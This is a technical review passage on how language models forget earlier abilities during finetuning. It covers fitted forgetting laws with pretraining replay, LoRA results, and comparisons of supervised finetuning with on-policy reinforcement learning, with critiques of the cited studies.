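Forgetting grows with the amount of finetuning data, D, and shrinks with model size, N. The formula multiplies N by 1 + Bp, where p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the training data. Adding pretraining text therefore has the same effect on the middle term as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For code from GitHub, B is 1,512, so a 1% share has the same effect as making the model about 16 times larger.

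The other constants for GitHub are A = 85, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. With the smallest model and 30 million tokens, D^β is about 293 and N^α about 44,000. The middle term is then 85 × 293 / 44,000, or 0.57, and total forgetting is 0.62. With 1% pretraining text, the middle term shrinks by a factor of 16.1^0.61, or about 5.5, and forgetting comes to 0.15. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

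| Model | Pretraining text | Forgetting at 300,000 tokens | Forgetting at 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | None | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 41 million parameters | 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | None | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 1% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Replay can't remove the constant E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to their finetuning learning rate. That rate is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, so it would undo some of the benefit of pretraining's final low-rate phase even if the model trained only on more pretraining text.

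Replay helps more when the new data differs more from the pretraining data. According to the fitted constants, mixing in 1% pretraining text divides the middle term by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems but only by 2 for Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining data. Replay barely changed the loss on any of the new domains, and with little finetuning data it sometimes lowered that loss by reducing overfitting.

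D counts distinct tokens, so this law is more relevant to training set size than Kalajdzievski's law for update steps. But the number of steps also grew with D, because Bethune's group evaluated each model when its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, and models trained on larger datasets took longer to reach that point. They think forgetting grows with D because the model trains for longer and drifts further. The law therefore applies to a developer who trains until that loss stops falling, and it doesn't show that variety in the data causes forgetting.

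The fit is also less precise than its average error of 0.49% suggests, because that is a percentage of the whole loss. If the loss is around 3, the error is about 0.015, which is only about 2% of 0.62 but 25% of 0.06.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the law predicts that forgetting would rise by only about 0.02 between the two sizes of code dataset, even without replay. This seems hard to reconcile with the steady decline that Luo and colleagues saw in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the prediction is a long extrapolation. The models used to fit the law were pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, and Marek's experiments suggest that models pretrained on more text forget more.

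Developers don't need much text for replay. One run reached its best point after about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. When Bethune's group limited the supply of replay text, a few tokens were enough for small finetuning sets. With large sets, the model saw the same replay text so often that it overfitted to it and forgot more, so the supply should grow with the finetuning set.

### Replay with LoRA

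Bethune's group used only full finetuning and left parameter-efficient methods to later work. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same law to LoRA in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. They finetuned a model on growing portions of 12 domains, from 2 million tokens of emails to over 100 million tokens of web text, and measured its loss on held-out pretraining text. They dropped p from the formula because they held it at about 1%. Their own method, AlignGuard-LoRA, penalises changes in directions that matter to safety. For this method, they replaced N with (1 + Γr)N and reported up to 50% less forgetting.

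This would be the most direct evidence on how LoRA's forgetting grows with data, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. Das and colleagues used a single model size, so N^α is a constant and the data can't separate it from A. The extra factor in their own method is equally hard to tell apart from a smaller A. They also treat a smaller fitting error as a sign of less forgetting. On scientific papers the error drops from 0.48 to 0.31, but this only means the points lie closer to the fitted curve, which could happen even if the model forgot a great deal. The 0.48 for ordinary LoRA is also identical to the figure that Bethune's group published for full finetuning in that domain. The paper also gives the model's size as 13 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another.

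*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides better evidence that replay works with LoRA. It tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that ordinary LoRA caused serious forgetting. Replaying data that approximates the pretraining data cut forgetting to about a third of that level on average without impairing learning, and adding a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model cut it to less than a seventh. A penalty ten times as strong removed almost all forgetting but slightly impaired learning. These figures don't show how the benefit changes with the number of finetuning examples.

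Replay also makes high learning rates safer. When Marek and colleagues mixed English text into each batch of Spanish, they could train at a high rate and reach the target loss in fewer steps without the usual forgetting. For LoRA users, this could matter as much as the retention itself, because many of the worst results in earlier sections probably came from high learning rates.

Replay may also help the model learn the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replay made training on the target data up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. The gain was larger when the model had seen little of the target domain in pretraining.

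### When variety matters more than the number of examples

A dataset can also be too narrow. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to write Form, a language for very large algebraic calculations in particle physics. The training used QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. A program checked the Form code in the training data by running it.

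One model was trained on 2,465 fully specified tasks, each with a known output. The final model was trained on 4,633 examples, which added open-ended coding tasks, tutorial programs, and questions and answers about the language. When Chargeishvili gave both models 100 open-ended requests, 29% of the narrowly trained model's programs ran, compared with 83% of the final model's.

Having fewer examples doesn't explain the narrow model's lower score. On an earlier version of the test, a model trained on half of the mixed data (2,316 examples) scored 83.2%, while the narrow model scored 26.7% with slightly more data. A model trained on a quarter of the mixed data scored 76.2%. Verification doesn't explain the difference either, since a model trained on an earlier set of unverified code scored 90.1%.

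Qwen3-8B scored 0% on open-ended coding requests before any finetuning, so the narrow data did not destroy an existing ability, although Chargeishvili writes that it did. With a short guide to Form in the prompt, the original model scored 34%, the narrow model 62% and the final model 88%. The narrow training therefore helped with open-ended requests, but much less than the mixture did, and the shortfall came from a failure to generalise within the new domain rather than from forgetting.

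For general ability, Chargeishvili reports these scores:

| Benchmark | Original model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.5% | 73.9% | −2.6 points |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 90.5% | −1.5 points |
| HumanEval | 63.4% | 62.8% | −0.6 points |

The MMLU test had over 9,000 questions, so the loss on it is real. The other two changes are three problems out of 200 and one out of 164, which could easily be chance. The narrow model has no scores on these tests, so this experiment can't show whether a varied dataset protects general ability.

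Luo and colleagues' LoRA adapter lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 46 points, but Chargeishvili's results still show that such a large loss is not inevitable. Chargeishvili's adapter had the same rank and α, covered more of the model, and was trained for five passes over thousands of examples, although the base model and task were different.

### Training on the model's own answers

Training data is on-policy if it is sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or an older copy of the same model. Ordinary supervised finetuning uses off-policy data, while reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data. In PEFT-Arena, reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics with no loss of general ability, but it also used a much lower learning rate than supervised finetuning.

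Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning more fairly in *RL's Razor*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The answers for supervised finetuning on the first two came from stronger models. The reward for reinforcement learning was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models at overlapping ranges of learning rates and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the new skill improved, scores on six older benchmarks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but dropped substantially with supervised finetuning, most sharply in mathematics.

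Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting from the KL divergence between the finetuned and original models on new-task prompts. Their most thorough test used a small network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways. A curve predicting forgetting from KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights or activations had moved. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

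A made-up example shows why on-policy training should keep a network closer to the original. Suppose that any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the network gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "8" 0.09, "0" 0.01 and the odd digits 0.40 together. If it samples its own answers and trains on the correct ones, the probabilities become 0.83 for "4", 0.15 for "8" and 0.02 for "0". Their divergence from the original is −log 0.60, or 0.51. If a teacher instead labels every even digit "0", the network has to move all its probability to an answer it almost never gave, and the divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6, even though both networks are now always right about odd and even.

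(The main predictor measures KL from the original model to the new one. These two figures use the opposite direction, which is also the direction in the paper's proof that reinforcement learning favours nearby solutions. That version predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

If this account is right, a model should forget little during supervised finetuning when the training answers are close enough to its own. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld's group trained the network on the correct labels they had computed to have the smallest divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On chemistry, they tested the effect of where the answers came from separately from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. A method that sampled from the model and learned only from correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while an off-policy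 method with negative examples behaved like supervised finetuning.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on one of three tasks: following instructions, MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured forgetting as the average drop on the other tasks plus harder mathematics and two safety tests, in percentage points:

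| Model and target | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
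| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of these drops are so large that training probably changed how the models answer, not only what they know. After supervised training on Countdown, for example, Llama's score on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero.

In this experiment, supervised finetuning with a lower learning rate caused less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. Joshi and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of new-task accuracy in their tool-use experiment, so the tradeoff probably depends on the task.

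Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model's answers must be sampled to limit forgetting. Sampling them all from the original model before training, and keeping only the correct ones, still led to severe forgetting. Sampling a new set from the current model at the start of each epoch avoided most of it. In tests on two Qwen models, this version matched or beat ordinary supervised finetuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. Because it reuses the same prompts in every epoch but resamples the answers, the result hints that some of the forgetting usually attributed to extra epochs comes from fitting a fixed set of answers.

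*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for the tokens that cause forgetting. Supervised data contained many tokens that the model gave a low probability while being confident in a different one, whereas the model's own answers contained few. Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. A developer could try this on an existing dataset without sampling new answers.

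Models also seem to forget less when the teacher that wrote their training data is similar to them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models were trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same model family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

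More data can also help supervised finetuning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised finetuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when given enough data from a suitable source. This result concerns transfer to new problems, so it doesn't show how much a model forgets, but it is evidence against assuming that every extra example does harm.

### Does divergence really predict forgetting?

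Later tests of the link between KL divergence and forgetting have had mixed results. *TMS* (2026), which proposes another way to keep supervised data close to the model, found a strong relationship across methods, with the models that moved furthest from the original forgetting the most.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and loss. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but among the supervised models, larger divergences did not reliably come with larger losses. Training Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU with its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points, while training it with the larger model's answers gave a divergence of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points. The pooled correlation may understate the link within a task, because divergences were often in the hundreds on Countdown but never passed 50 on MMLU.

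*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models. On one dataset, models that diverged more also forgot more, but on the other, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six models, so neither result is strong. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a clearer exception, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more than a supervised one but retained more.

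There is good reason to expect that divergence on the new task won't always predict forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting in terms of divergence on prompts from the old task. Divergence on the new task can substitute for that only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. For example, a model finetuned on chemistry could barely change its answers about chemistry but still change its answers about a subject that never came up in training. Divergence on the new task is probably best used as a low-compute warning sign, alongside tests of the abilities a developer wants to keep.

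The evidence for LoRA is thin, since neither of the two main studies reports using it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that supervised finetuning stayed close to the original model when it used LoRA, or when the learning rate and training time were moderate. A higher learning rate made the model diverge faster, but a lower rate would eventually reach the same divergence with more steps. If the same holds for LoRA, it only delays the drift, and longer training on more data could still produce it. The same paper combined replay with on-policy data by having its models answer 5% of their old safety prompts again and adding those answers to the GSM8K training set, which helped preserve safe behaviour.

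### What on-policy data can't do

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simple simulation by Chen's group, the model began to forget once the new task was far enough from anything it already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found forgetting even on the training prompts. In mathematics, the model kept learning to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others it had solved earlier, and the share it could solve in 32 attempts fell. Replay greatly reduced this forgetting and improved the final scores.

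On-policy training also requires the model to give some right answers, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from. Qwen3-8B couldn't write any working programs for Chargeishvili's open-ended requests, so sampling from it and keeping the successes would have produced an empty dataset. With the guide to Form in the prompt, about a third of its programs ran. A developer could collect the programs that ran, check that they do what was requested, and train the model to write them without the guide.
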